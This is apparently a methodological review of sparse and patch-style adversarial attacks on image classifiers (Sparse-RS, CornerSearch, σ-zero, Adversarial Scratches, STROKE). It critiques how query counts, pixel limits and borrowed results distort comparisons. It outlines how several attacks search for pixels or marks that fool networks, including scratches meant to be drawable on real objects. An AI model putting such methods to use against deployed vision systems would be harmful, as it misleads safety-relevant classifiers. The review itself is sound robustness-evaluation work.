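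A query count therefore can't be interpreted without its pixel limit. The black-box version of PGD0 has a median of 42 queries on VGG with 150 pixels, less than half of Sparse-RS's median with 50. But when both have the same limit, Sparse-RS needs fewer queries and fools far more images. The attacker's goal affects the query count even more. With 150 pixels and up to 100,000 queries, targeted Sparse-RS fooled VGG on 98.2% of images but averaged 9,895 queries, 58 times the untargeted average.

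A simple model in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which introduces a gradient-guided relative of Sparse-RS, helps to explain why extra pixels save so many queries. Suppose γ of an image's N pixels are helpful to the attacker, and the attack succeeds once r of them are among its k changed pixels. Each step swaps one random changed pixel for one random unchanged pixel, and the search keeps the swap if it gains a helpful pixel. If the search already holds j helpful pixels, it has to discard one of the k − j others and pick one of the γ − j helpful pixels it lacks. The expected number of steps to gain the next one is

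k(N − k) / ((k − j)(γ − j)),

and adding these terms from the starting value of j up to r − 1 gives the expected length of the search.

In an image of 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful, a random start includes about one helpful pixel if k is 20 and about three if k is 60. If the attack needs 10 helpful pixels, the formula gives about 280 steps when k is 20 and 171 when k is 60. If it needs 20, the figures are about 2,050 and 535. The harder image benefits more from the larger k because, when k is 20, the search ends up with hardly any useless pixels to discard, so most swaps would give up a helpful one. This fits Sparse-RS's results. On both networks, the average, which depends more on hard images, fell by a larger factor than the median.

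### Fifty pixels and fifty channel values

A limit of 50 can also apply to either pixels or channel values. An attack limited to 50 pixels may change all 150 of their channel values, while an attack limited to 50 channel values may spread its changes over 50 pixels or concentrate them in as few as 17. The pixel limit is looser, because any change to 50 channel values also satisfies a limit of 50 pixels, but the reverse doesn't hold.

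Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS under both limits and warn that the results are not directly comparable. They report robust error.

| Limit | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| 50 channel values | 92.8% | 88.8% |

The gaps look modest because both networks are close to total failure. The stricter limit raised the number of images that survived from 9 to 36 of the 500 on VGG and from 21 to 56 on ResNet. The difference is much larger on small CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 24. One network, trained to resist changes with a small L1 size (the sum of all the differences, ignoring signs), had a robust error of 81.0% when Sparse-RS could change 24 pixels and 38.3% when it could change 24 channel values, so confusing the two limits would misstate its error by a factor of about two.

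### Attacks that look for the smallest number of pixels

Some sparse attacks try to change as few pixels as possible instead of fixing the number in advance. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch first changes one pixel at a time, trying all eight combinations of extreme channel values, and ranks these changes by how far they push the scores towards a wrong label. It then combines highly ranked changes, starting with two pixels, then three and so on, until the label changes or the number of pixels reaches a cap.

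The natural results to report are a fooling rate and the average or median number of pixels changed. On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch fooled 99.56% of images with an average of 2.75 pixels and a median of 2. These pixel counts have the same survivor bias as query counts, since a failed run has no pixel count. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, CornerSearch changed an average of 9.21 pixels and the Pointwise Attack 8.82, though CornerSearch had the lower median, 7 against 8. CornerSearch also fooled more images, 97.38% against 92.35%, so its extra successes on hard images may account for its higher average.

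CornerSearch needs many queries for large images. Its first stage alone takes eight per pixel, or 401,408 for a 224 × 224 image. In the Sparse-RS comparison, Croce and colleagues allowed it another 200,000 for the second stage, for a total of about 600,000, or 60 times the limit for Sparse-RS. At the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Google once charged, attacking one photograph would cost about $900. Croce and colleagues ran CornerSearch on only 100 images and call the result "only partially comparable". With 50 pixels, its robust error was 82.0% on VGG and 72.0% on ResNet, well below Sparse-RS's on both. Because CornerSearch had so many more queries, the unequal query limits strengthen the case for Sparse-RS at 50 pixels.

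The fixed limit also puts CornerSearch at a disadvantage because a success with 3 pixels counts the same as one with 50, and a success with 51 counts as a failure. Croce and Hein's own test on a simplified version of ImageNet, with nine broad classes, shows how much this scoring can hide. They let CornerSearch change up to 1,000 pixels and compared it with SparseFool, a gradient-based attack.

| | CornerSearch | SparseFool |
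|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate, up to 1,000 pixels for CornerSearch | 93.3% | 100% |
| Fooling rate with at most 100 pixels | 64.0% | 49.4% |
| Median pixels changed | 50 | 101 |

SparseFool has a higher fooling rate than CornerSearch when there is no limit on the number of pixels changed, but a lower one when the limit is 100. At a limit of 50, about half of CornerSearch's successes would become failures. If a table reported only one of these fooling rates, the choice of limit would determine which attack ranked higher.

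### A fair comparison between the two kinds

The remedy is again to plot fooling rate against the size limit, which here is the number of pixels. A minimising attack gives the whole curve in one run, from the smallest number of pixels with which it succeeded on each image. Sparse-RS needs a separate run for each limit, because it always uses all the pixels it is allowed, so you can't tell from a success whether fewer would have been enough. Croce and Hein drew such curves in 2019 by running the gradient-based version of PGD0 at ten limits.

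Each point on the two curves should allow the same number of queries. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) adapted their own minimising attack to this kind of test by discarding every altered image that exceeded the limit and stopping the search as soon as it found one within the limit. Without early stopping, the attack would waste queries on shrinking a change that was already small enough.

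Equal budgets are harder to define when one attack uses gradients. Each step of σ-zero runs the network forwards once and backwards once, so Cinà and colleagues gave it 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000 queries. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* instead counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which would put σ-zero's budget at 3,000 forward passes. Either way of counting makes sense for someone testing their own network, but not for a black-box attacker, who can't run the network backwards.

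Comparisons also need a common unit, and σ-zero minimises the number of changed channel values rather than pixels. Both papers tested it on the same hardened vision transformer, XCiT-S12, along with Sparse-RS and sPGD. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) introduced sPGD, a gradient-based attack with a fixed limit. The table gives robust error.

| Limit | σ-zero | sPGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
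| 100 channel values | 78.8% | 66.3% | 45.9% |
| 50 pixels | 62.8% | 69.5% | 59.7% |

σ-zero leads sPGD by more than 12 points in one test and trails by almost 7 in the other. The likeliest reason is that σ-zero gains nothing by putting several of its changes in the same pixel, so it spreads them out and exceeds the pixel limit. The second test also gave σ-zero and sPGD ten times as many steps and used different images, so the unit may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a minimising attack deserves a test in the unit it minimises, or at least a note that it had a different goal.

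The curve should also leave out images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Cinà and colleagues record the smallest change for such an image as zero, which makes their success rate a robust error and lowers their medians. The median change found by σ-zero was 5 channel values on an ordinary ResNet-18 but only 3 on one hardened ImageNet network, which mislabels about 37% of images before any attack, compared with 23% for the ordinary one. At a limit of 24 channel values, the fooling rates on initially correct images work out at about 63% for the hardened network and 77% for the ordinary one, so the hardened network is harder to fool at that limit, as expected.

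### When a weak attack makes a model look robust

Sparse-RS also changed the assessment of two MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, which had a reputation for resisting many kinds of attack. Both choose a label by running an optimisation for every image, so obtaining gradients through them takes too much computation, and their inventors tested them only with black-box attacks. Croce and colleagues attacked both classifiers by changing at most 12 pixels, allowing CornerSearch 50,000 queries and Sparse-RS five runs of 10,000 each. They took the figures for the Pointwise Attack from the inventors' paper.

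| Attack | Robust error, ABS | Robust error, Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise Attack | 31% | 23% |
| CornerSearch | 29% | 28% |
| Sparse-RS | 55% | 51% |

The test used only 100 images, but the gaps of 24 and 23 points over the best earlier attack are more than three standard errors. The classifiers were the same, so the earlier attacks had missed altered images that would have fooled them.

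A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is robust, because another search or a larger budget might succeed. The fooling rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of vulnerable images, and the share that survives is an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical guarantee that no allowed change can alter the label, which some "certified" defences provide.

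The upper bound can be very loose when the test uses the same attack as the training. Zhong and Liu tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on images altered by PGD0. With a limit of 20 pixels, PGD0 produced a robust error of 38.9%, and Sparse-RS produced 95.1%. Their own attack, sPGD, has the same weakness. Against a network trained with it, the better of two versions of sPGD reached a robust error of 24.7%, while Sparse-RS reached 63.8%. Zhong and Liu attribute such gaps to gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points towards the changes that would fool the network. Gradient masking doesn't affect Sparse-RS, because it doesn't use gradients.

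On networks trained to resist L1 or L2 changes, sPGD was the stronger attack. Zhong and Liu therefore combined two versions of sPGD with Sparse-RS in a test called sparse-AutoAttack, which counts an image as fooled if any of the three succeeds. This gives a tighter bound than any of the three alone, but it can still miss images that another attack would fool. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested its new attack, GRS, on another network trained with sPGD. Sparse-AutoAttack reached a robust error of 38.7%, GRS reached 42.0%, and the two together reached 43.7%.

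### Pixel limits in recent evaluations

Papers from 2025 and 2026 generally fix the number of pixels and report robust accuracy, usually with one main limit per dataset and a few supplementary ones. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) uses a single limit in each table, such as 10 pixels for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Zhong and Liu use 20 for their main CIFAR-10 results, add tables for 10 and 15 in an appendix, and plot one comparison from 0 to 50. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which calls sparse-AutoAttack the current standard, uses 50 pixels for its main ImageNet results but also reports results for 20 and 100.

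Those extra limits change the ranking. The figures below are robust errors on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 steps or queries for each attack.

| Network | Attack | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Sparse-RS | 80.0% | 94.7% | 98.3% |
| | sPGD | 76.1% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| | Sparse-AutoAttack | 82.4% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| | GRS | 82.8% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
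| Hardened XCiT-S12 | Sparse-RS | 48.8% | 59.7% | 66.0% |
| | sPGD | 52.0% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| | Sparse-AutoAttack | 53.9% | 71.6% | 85.3% |
| | GRS | 55.4% | 73.6% | 85.5% |

On the ordinary network, Sparse-RS beats sPGD at 20 pixels and loses to it at 50 and 100. On the hardened network, it trails at all three limits, by 3 points at 20 pixels and 18 at 100. Zhong and Liu saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 and suggest that a small pixel limit leaves fewer combinations to search, which suits a method that picks pixels at random. Sparse-RS's 94.7% at 50 pixels on the ordinary ResNet-50 roughly replicates the 95.8% that Croce and colleagues found on a smaller set of images.

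As in *BlackboxBench*, a loose limit can make attacks hard to tell apart. Zhong and Liu let attacks change 200 pixels in photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and every attack they list reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.6% or less.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* supplements its close comparison of GRS and sparse-AutoAttack with a count that most papers omit, the number of images each attack fooled that the other did not. On XCiT-S12 with a limit of 50 pixels, GRS alone fooled 50 images and sparse-AutoAttack alone fooled 30, so GRS's 2-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On the ordinary ResNet-50 with the same limit, GRS alone fooled 6 and sparse-AutoAttack alone fooled 13, too few to show which attack is better.

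Query counts matter less in these evaluations, which mostly use gradients to measure how robust a network is, but they remain central for decision-based sparse attacks. According to *RLGPA* (2026), methods such as the Pointwise Attack and SparseEvo shrink an existing change, so the natural comparison is how many changed pixels remain after a given number of queries. *RLGPA* uses gradient-based attacks such as σ-zero as references when comparing fooling rate against pixel count, but leaves them out when comparing queries against pixel count because they don't work by querying the target.

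## Adversarial Scratches: comparing shapes with equal pixel counts

A limit on the number of changed pixels doesn't restrict how they are arranged. Four hundred pixels can be scattered over a photograph, fill a small square or form a few thin lines, and some arrangements may work better for an attacker than others. Giulivi and colleagues compared these shapes on ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Their own attack, Adversarial Scratches, draws thin curves across the image, while the rival attacks change a square patch or scattered pixels. For each attack, they report the fooling rate and the average and median number of queries.

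Adversarial Scratches uses curves so that someone could, in principle, carry out the attack on a real object with a marker or a spray can. The paper calls an attack "deployable" if it changes only pixels on the target object and keeps them in a small connected region. Scattered pixels fail the second condition, which matters because it would be hard to put dozens of separate dots on an object in exactly the right positions. All the experiments altered digital images, so they don't show whether scratches work on physical objects.

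Each scratch is a Bézier curve, a smooth line defined by three control points. Nine numbers describe it, six for the coordinates of the points and three for the colour channels. Each channel is set to its minimum or maximum, so there are eight possible colours. An optimiser proposes the nine numbers for every scratch. The attack then draws the curves, cuts off anything beyond the pixel limit, queries the classifier and passes the result back to the optimiser. It stops when the classifier gives a wrong label or the queries run out.

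### Pixels allowed and pixels used

The competing attacks in the main test change a 20 × 20 patch, or 400 pixels. To match this, Giulivi and colleagues allowed three scratches of at most 133 pixels each, or 399 in total.

An earlier version of the attack shows why the pixel counts need to match. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (Jere, Rossi and colleagues, 2019) compared a single scratch with a one-pixel attack. The scratch fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 75.79% of images within 2,500 queries, and the one-pixel attack fooled it on 5.63% within 20,000. But the scratch covered 3.78% of the image on average, or about 39 of the 1,024 pixels. An attack that can change 39 times as many pixels should fool the network more often, so the result is little evidence that the scratch shape itself makes the attack more effective.

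Pixel counts don't show whether the changed pixels have valid colours, which can matter when comparing success rates. The highest rates that Jere and colleagues report, 98.77% on ImageNet and 97.20% on CIFAR-10, come from runs that allowed channel values outside the valid image range. With values kept within that range, three curves fooled ResNet-50 on only 73% of ImageNet images, even though any wrong label counted as a success in that test and the higher rates were for targeted attacks. The tests also differed in their query limits and search methods, so the colours may not explain the whole gap.

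Attacks with the same pixel limit don't necessarily change the same number of pixels either. A patch always fills its 400 pixels, while the three scratches changed 331.9 on average, because the attack shortens curves that are too long but doesn't lengthen short ones, and a pixel where two curves cross counts only once. Scratches did better than patches in the main test even though they changed 17% fewer pixels.

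Giulivi and colleagues also varied the number of scratches while keeping the total allowance at about 400 pixels. The query statistics cover successes only.

| Scratches allowed | Pixels changed, on average | Fooling rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 400 pixels | 187 | 89.6% | 509 | 54 |
| 2 of 200 pixels | 280 | 96.6% | 316 | 37 |
| 3 of 133 pixels | 332 | 97.9% | 302 | 27 |
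| 4 of 100 pixels | 360 | 97.9% | 281 | 24 |
| 5 of 80 pixels | 373 | 97.9% | 301 | 23 |

The allowance hardly varies, but the number of pixels used doubles from the first row to the last. Part of the improvement from one scratch to three may therefore come from changing more pixels rather than adding curves.

A paper should report both the number of pixels an attack is allowed to change and the number it actually changes. The allowance determines which altered images count as successes, and the number used describes how much of the picture changed. The main scratch attack shouldn't be treated as a 332-pixel attack, because 332 is an average and a scratch attack limited to 332 pixels might fail on some of the images. The two numbers can also be far apart. In a small test on Microsoft's image captioning service, the attack could use three scratches of up to 500 pixels each, but the successful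 examples changed far fewer than 1,500 pixels in total.

Giulivi and colleagues left out attacks with L1, L2 or L∞ limits, arguing that no such limit allows changes comparable to those under a given L0 limit. The arithmetic supports this. With channel values scaled from 0 to 1, three scratches of 133 pixels each can have an L2 size of up to 34.6. An L2 limit of that size would also let another attack change every channel value in the photograph by nearly 23 on the scale from 0 to 255.

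### A table with two kinds of average

The main table in *Adversarial Scratches* compares the curves with three patch attacks. Patch-RS, the version of Sparse-RS for patches, makes four changes to the patch's colours for every change to its position. PatchAttack uses reinforcement learning to place a textured patch. The black-box version of LOAP used here estimates the gradient from queries and follows it.

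| Attack | Fooling rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP | 40.6% | 6,870 | 10,000 |
| PatchAttack | 49.6% | 5,722 | 5,280 |
| Patch-RS | 79.5% | 2,808 | 438 |
| Scratches | 97.9% | 302 | 27 |

On these figures, scratches need about one ninth as many queries as Patch-RS on average, but the two averages cover different sets of images. Giulivi and colleagues define theirs over successful attacks only. They copied the patch results from Croce and colleagues, whose setup they call equivalent. The patch averages cover all 500 test images, including the failures.

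A careful reader could suspect the problem from the table alone, because LOAP's median equals the query limit. That is normal if most attacks fail and the median includes failures. If the median covered only successes, half of them would have had to come on the last query.

The usual conversion, which assumes that each failure used 10,000 queries, puts the figures on the same basis. It raises the average for scratches from 302 queries per success to 506 over all images. For Patch-RS, failures account for 2,050 of the 2,808 queries averaged over all images, and the remainder works out to 953 per success.

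| Attack | Successes-only average | All-images average | Queries spent per fooled image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP | 2,291 | 6,870 | 16,900 |
| PatchAttack | unknown | 5,722 | 11,700 |
| Patch-RS | 953 | 2,808 | 3,530 |
| Scratches | 302 | 506 | 517 |

Scratches still come first, but their lead over Patch-RS shrinks from a factor of 9.3 to 5.6 over all images and 3.2 over successes.

The medians change less. Scratches fooled 97.9% of images, so their median of 27 queries over successes alone is close to their median over all images, and comparing it with Patch-RS's all-image median of 438 is almost fair. Patch-RS's median over successes alone would be lower, but calculating it requires the individual query counts.

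The conversion doesn't work for PatchAttack because the attack can stop early on an image it is failing to fool. It fooled 49.0% of images in the original table (the 49.6% appears to be a copying error), so if every failure had used 10,000 queries, the median over all images would have been 10,000 rather than 5,280. The formula therefore gives only a lower bound for the successes-only average. If failures used at most 10,000 queries each, they contributed at most 5,100 to the overall average of 5,722, so successes averaged at least 1,270 queries.

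Croce and colleagues' full table shows how much early stopping can improve the average query count. They tested 20 × 20 patches in untargeted attacks with up to 10,000 queries, and 40 × 40 patches in targeted attacks with up to 50,000. Each cell below gives the fooling rate and the average and median query counts over all images. Two of the attacks use the Sparse-RS search for the patch's position but use SignHunter or Square Attack to choose its colours.

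| Attack | VGG, untargeted | ResNet, untargeted | VGG, targeted | ResNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP, estimated gradient | 55.1%, 5,879, 7,230 | 40.6%, 6,870, 10,000 | 23.9%, 44,134, 50,000 | 18.4%, 45,370, 50,000 |
| PatchAttack | 46.1%, 6,085, 8,080 | 49.0%, 5,722, 5,280 | 5.1%, 29,934, 34,000 | 6.0%, 31,690, 34,667 |
| Sparse-RS with SignHunter | 82.6%, 2,479, 514 | 75.3%, 3,290, 549 | 63.6%, 25,634, 19,026 | 48.6%, 31,250, 50,000 |
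| Sparse-RS with Square Attack | 85.6%, 2,367, 533 | 78.5%, 2,877, 458 | 70.9%, 23,749, 15,569 | 53.7%, 32,290, 40,122 |
| Patch-RS | 87.8%, 2,160, 429 | 79.5%, 2,808, 438 | 72.7%, 22,912, 14,407 | 55.6%, 30,290, 34,775 |
| LOAP, true gradient | 98.3% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |

In the targeted test on ResNet, PatchAttack fooled only 6.0% of images, but its average query count is lower than that of Sparse-RS with Square Attack, which fooled 53.7%. It also has the lowest median in the column. The conversion formula fails for PatchAttack's average of 31,690 queries. Failures at 50,000 queries each would contribute 47,000 to that average, so the successes would need a negative number of queries. Croce and colleagues mark PatchAttack's query figures with an asterisk for this reason, but *Adversarial Scratches* omits the asterisk from its table.

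Queries per fooled image is a better measure here because it can be calculated from only the total number of queries and the number of successes. In the targeted ResNet test, PatchAttack used about 528,000 queries per fooled image and Patch-RS used about 54,500.

Giulivi and colleagues also ran a comparison that used no results taken from other papers. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on traffic signs and let each attack change only pixels on the sign, which required modifying Patch-RS to stay inside the sign.

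| Attack | Fooling rate | Successes-only average | Successes-only median | All-images average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS, modified | 97.5% | 366 | 195 | 607 |
| Scratches | 100% | 68 | 6 | 68 |

The last column again counts each failure as 10,000 queries. Scratches need fewer queries by a factor of 5.4 when averaged over successes and 8.9 when averaged over all images, so counting failures widens the gap in this test. The exact factors are uncertain because the average for scratches had a standard deviation of 31 across five random seeds, nearly half its value, but there is little doubt that scratches need fewer queries. This test is better evidence for scratches than the main table because both rows follow the same rules.

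Recent papers still differ on these conventions. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, averages queries over successful attacks only. In its CIFAR-10 tests of a sparse attack against one randomised defence, the average is 254 queries at a fooling rate of 89.0% with 10 pixels allowed, and 51 queries at 98.3% with 30. The 10-pixel average therefore leaves out many more failures. *RLGPA* requires every attack in a numerical comparison to use the same image preprocessing and to calculate its success rate over the same set of images.

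### One patch against three scratches

Even with the averages corrected, the shapes differ in how freely they can be placed. The attack in the main table uses three separate curves, which can reach distant parts of the photograph, while each competing attack uses a single patch. Giulivi and colleagues acknowledge that additional scratches make an attack harder to deploy, because someone would have to position them correctly relative to each other.

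Their test with one 400-pixel scratch is a closer match. The scratch fooled 89.6% of images, ten points more than Patch-RS. It averaged 509 queries over successes, or about 1,500 over all images if each failure counts as 10,000 queries. Patch-RS needed 1.9 times as many on either basis. The single scratch also changed fewer than half as many pixels as the patch, which counts in its favour. Four patches of 10 × 10 would also have been a good match for the three scratches, but Giulivi and colleagues didn't test them.

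An attack can also vary a patch and a scratch in different ways. A 20 × 20 patch has only 205 × 205, or about 42,000, possible positions in a 224 × 224 image, but each of its pixels can have a different colour. A scratch has one colour throughout and can follow a huge number of paths. Neither search space contains the other, even when the two shapes have the same number of pixels.

The attacks also use different search methods, which accounts for much of the difference in fooling rates. Giulivi and colleagues tried four optimisers with the same three scratches.

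| Optimiser | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Random search, as in Sparse-RS | 83.6% |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 90.5% |
| Differential evolution | 93.9% |
| Neuro-genetic optimisation (used in the main test) | 97.9% |

With random search, scratches beat Patch-RS by 4.1 points instead of 18.4. That lead is about two standard errors for separate samples of 1,000 and 500 images, so it is weak evidence that the shape alone helps. The comparison may still slightly disadvantage scratches, because Croce and colleagues designed the random search in Patch-RS specifically for patches, while the scratch version is an adaptation.

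Other evidence suggests that shape matters. LOAP, which uses the network's true gradient, fooled ResNet on 82.2% of images with a 20 × 20 patch, barely more than Patch-RS. If even full access to the network adds so little, a better black-box optimiser probably wouldn't bring patches up to the scratches' 97.9%. This isn't conclusive, since a white-box attack can also miss patches that would have worked. The scratches probably owe their lead to both the shape and the optimiser, but the main table doesn't show how much each contributes.

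Colour also matters. When Giulivi and colleagues replaced the saturated colours with colours already in the photograph, keeping the number and maximum length of the scratches the same, the fooling rate fell from 97.9% to 87.7% and the average query count for successful attacks rose from 302 to 757. Two attacks with equal pixel counts can therefore differ considerably in strength because one changes each pixel more.

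### Fifty pixels in a line or anywhere

A second comparison includes two attacks that can change scattered pixels, SimBA and the main version of Sparse-RS, which Giulivi and colleagues call the "any-pixel" attack. The query statistics in their table cover only successes. The last column adds the failures, counted as 10,000 queries each, for the two attacks that had that limit.

| Pixel limit | Attack | Fooling rate | Successes-only average | Successes-only median | All-images average |
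|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | SimBA | 71.3% | 500 | 457 | – |
| | Scratches | 97.9% | 302 | 27 | 506 |
| | Any-pixel | 99.9% | 154 | 25 | 164 |
| 50 | SimBA | 12.1% | 72.6 | 68 | – |
| | Scratches | 55.8% | 866 | 75 | 4,903 |
| | Any-pixel | 83.9% | 1,899 | 906 | 3,203 |

With 50 pixels, a single scratch needs fewer than half as many queries as the any-pixel attack when only successful attacks are counted. Over all images, the scratch uses more queries than the any-pixel attack. It averages 4,903 per image, and 4,420 of those come from the 44.2% of images it failed to fool. The any-pixel attack fooled 28 more images in every hundred, so survivor bias probably raised its average over successes by including harder images.

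The reversal depends on how many queries are counted for each failure. The scratch would keep the lower average if that number were below about 3,950. But both attacks had a limit of 10,000 queries, so the any-pixel attack uses fewer on average if every failed run continues to the limit.

The medians of 75 and 906 are misleading for the same reason. At their medians, the scratch attack had fooled about 28% of all images and the any-pixel attack about 42%.

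With 50 pixels, SimBA has by far the lowest average query count, 72.6, but it fooled only 12.1% of images. Giulivi and colleagues stopped it after 150 steps of one or two queries each, so no success could have taken more than about 300 queries, however inefficient the search was.

Adversarial Scratches limits SimBA to three steps per allowed pixel because SimBA changes one channel value at a time. SimBA can then change as many channel values as the other attacks and spread them over three times as many pixels, so the paper argues that the comparison favours SimBA. This is true of the pixel count, but the shorter query limit works against SimBA, and its step size may too. With the step length of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 150 steps on different channel values produce a perturbation with an L2 size of 2.4, while changing 50 pixels from black to white produces one of 12.2.

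The query limit alone doesn't explain why SimBA came last. With 50 pixels, scratches had fooled 28% of images after 75 queries, more than twice SimBA's final rate. With 400 pixels, SimBA had 1,200 steps and reached 71.3%. Scratches averaged 302 queries per success in that test, so at most about a quarter of their successes took more than 1,200 queries, and they must have fooled at least 73% of images within 1,200 queries.

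Giulivi and colleagues call the comparison with non-deployable attacks "unfair" to scratches, because those attacks can choose from many more possible changes. One scratch has nine adjustable numbers, while the any-pixel attack has five for every pixel (two coordinates and three channel values), or 250 for 50 pixels. A scratch whose control points lie on whole pixels has about 10¹⁵ possible settings, while the any-pixel attack has more than 10²¹⁵ combinations of 50 positions and extreme colours. The comparison is unfair as a way to find the better deployable attack, since the any-pixel attack can't be deployed.

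The any-pixel attack is still useful as a reference, which is why Giulivi and colleagues include it. An attack that can change any 50 pixels can also produce any 50-pixel scratch, so with a perfect search its fooling rate could never be lower than the scratch attack's. The gap between the two rates therefore estimates how much an attacker loses by keeping the pixels together in a line. The estimated loss is 2 points with 400 pixels and 28 points with 50. The true loss may be larger, because the any-pixel search probably misses some solutions.

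Giulivi and colleagues say the large loss at 50 pixels occurs because such a short scratch no longer has the features that mislead the network. A simpler possible explanation is that a 50-pixel line can cover only one part of the photograph, while scattered pixels can act on several parts at once. Testing several shorter scratches totalling 50 pixels would help distinguish these explanations, but Giulivi and colleagues used only one scratch at this limit.

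No such guarantee applies to query counts. An attack with fewer possible changes may find a successful one sooner, and Giulivi and colleagues attribute the scratches' performance to their small search space. The paper's table gives limited support for this explanation. With 400 pixels, the any-pixel attack has about 74 times as many adjustable numbers as the three scratches, yet it needs about half as many queries on average and has nearly the same median.

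### Two results for the any-pixel attack

The any-pixel attack has a fooling rate of 83.9% in *Adversarial Scratches* but 94.6% in Croce and colleagues' own test. Both tests used a ResNet-50, a limit of 50 pixels and up to 10,000 queries. Over all images, the attack averaged about 3,203 queries in the first test and 1,176 in the second. Counting only successful attacks, the averages were 1,899 and about 670, respectively.

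Chance doesn't explain the 10.7-point gap. Croce and colleagues' rate comes from about 389 correctly classified images. Even if Giulivi and colleagues used only 500 images for this comparison, the gap would be more than five standard errors. Variation between random seeds is also too small to explain it, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five runs.

One possible cause of the gap is a confusion between pixels and channel values. With the stricter limit of 50 channel values, Croce and colleagues found a robust error of 88.8%, which corresponds to a fooling rate of 85.6%. *Adversarial Scratches* reports 83.9%, so if Giulivi and colleagues accidentally ran the stricter version, that would account for almost the whole gap. But they describe the limit as one on pixels, and the close match could be a coincidence.

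Different network weights, image preprocessing or attack settings could also be responsible. The attack's main setting controls how many pixels it swaps at each step, and Croce and colleagues set it to 0.3 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet and 0.1 for targeted ones. The row in *Adversarial Scratches* also mistakenly describes the 50-pixel attack as changing "Any 400 pixels in the image". Probably only the description is wrong, because the same attack fooled 99.9% of images when it was actually allowed to change 400 pixels.

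The cause is not established, but the higher figure has more support because the test in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* roughly replicated it. If the higher figure is right, the any-pixel attack needs fewer queries than the 50-pixel scratch even when only successes are averaged, about 670 compared with 866. The reversal in the table would then come from an unusually weak run of the any-pixel attack as well as from leaving out failures. Replacing the row with Croce and colleagues' numbers would again mix results from different images. A better check would be to run their published code on the images used for the scratches, once with a limit of 50 pixels and once with a limit of 50 channel values.

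## STROKE: limits on average and results taken from other papers

While testing STROKE, Gupta and colleagues reran two competing attacks and got different figures from the published ones. STROKE is a score-based attack that covers small parts of a photograph with straight, single-coloured rectangles. In the main untargeted test, each rectangle is 24 pixels long and 1 or 2 pixels wide.

STROKE adds marks one at a time. For each mark, it tries 25 random combinations of position, angle and colour, and keeps the one that gives the original label the lowest probability. At some point it stops adding marks and tests 25 replacements for each existing one, keeping any that lower the probability further.

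The table compares STROKE with Patch-RS, which changes a single square patch, and with a newer attack from *IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025). *IMPACT* uses an evolutionary search to choose the shape, number, position and content of several irregular patches together. The table gives fooling rates and all-images averages on ResNet-50, for 500 ImageNet images and a limit of 10,000 queries.

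| Nominal area | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8%, 1,469 | 90.0%, 1,518 | 88.2%, 1,990 |
| 2% | 98.4%, 796 | 96.4%, 1,044 | 93.6%, 1,408 |

STROKE leads on both measures at both sizes. But it follows a different area rule from the other methods, and Gupta and colleagues took the results for those methods from the IMPACT paper.

### A limit on the average area

Patch-RS and IMPACT must stay within the area limit on every image. STROKE stops adding marks when the average area covered across the batch of images reaches the threshold. It also stops at a maximum number of marks per image, but the paper doesn't give that number. Gupta and colleagues call their areas "nominal" and acknowledge that the attacks control area differently.

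STROKE stops adding marks to an image once the classifier mislabels it, but the image still counts towards the average. Easy images therefore keep the average low while hard images collect more marks. If 90% of the images stop with 0.2% of their pixels covered, the other 10% can reach (2 − 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.1, or about 18%, before the average reaches 2%. On a 224 × 224 image, that is roughly 190 marks of 48 pixels each, which STROKE could place in about 4,750 queries.

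That is an extreme case, but the paper's own results suggest that hard images did exceed the limit. In one test on ResNet-50, with marks of 18 × 2 pixels, Gupta and colleagues ran a version that only adds marks and stops after the adding phase. It fooled 64.0% of images with the area threshold at 1% and 95.6% with the threshold at 2%. So 36% of the images were still unfooled when the average reached 1%, and only those could receive more marks. To raise the average over all images by one percentage point, those 36% had to gain at least 1/0.36, or 2.8 points, on average. They already had about 1% or more, so they must have ended with an average of at least 3.8%, nearly twice the nominal limit. This assumes that the area threshold, not the cap on marks, ended both runs.

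On VGG-16, the threshold can't have had any effect. At the 2% setting, STROKE fooled every image with an average of 176 queries. At 25 queries per mark, that is at most about eight marks per image on average, or 0.8% of the picture, which is well below 2%. Only the cap on marks limited how much of a hard image STROKE could cover. With marks of this size, a cap of 21 would hold every image to about 2%, and a cap of 190 would allow 18%.

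In the same figures, STROKE covered much less of a typical VGG-16 image than Patch-RS, which always covers the full area allowed. So STROKE might still win under a strict limit, but the published results aren't enough to tell. Its code logs how much of each image the attack covers, but the paper doesn't report those numbers.

The rule also makes the result for one photograph depend on the others in the batch. Adding easy photographs to a test would let STROKE put more marks on the hard ones. If it attacked each photograph separately, the average would be that photograph's own coverage, and the 2% limit would apply to each one, give or take one mark.

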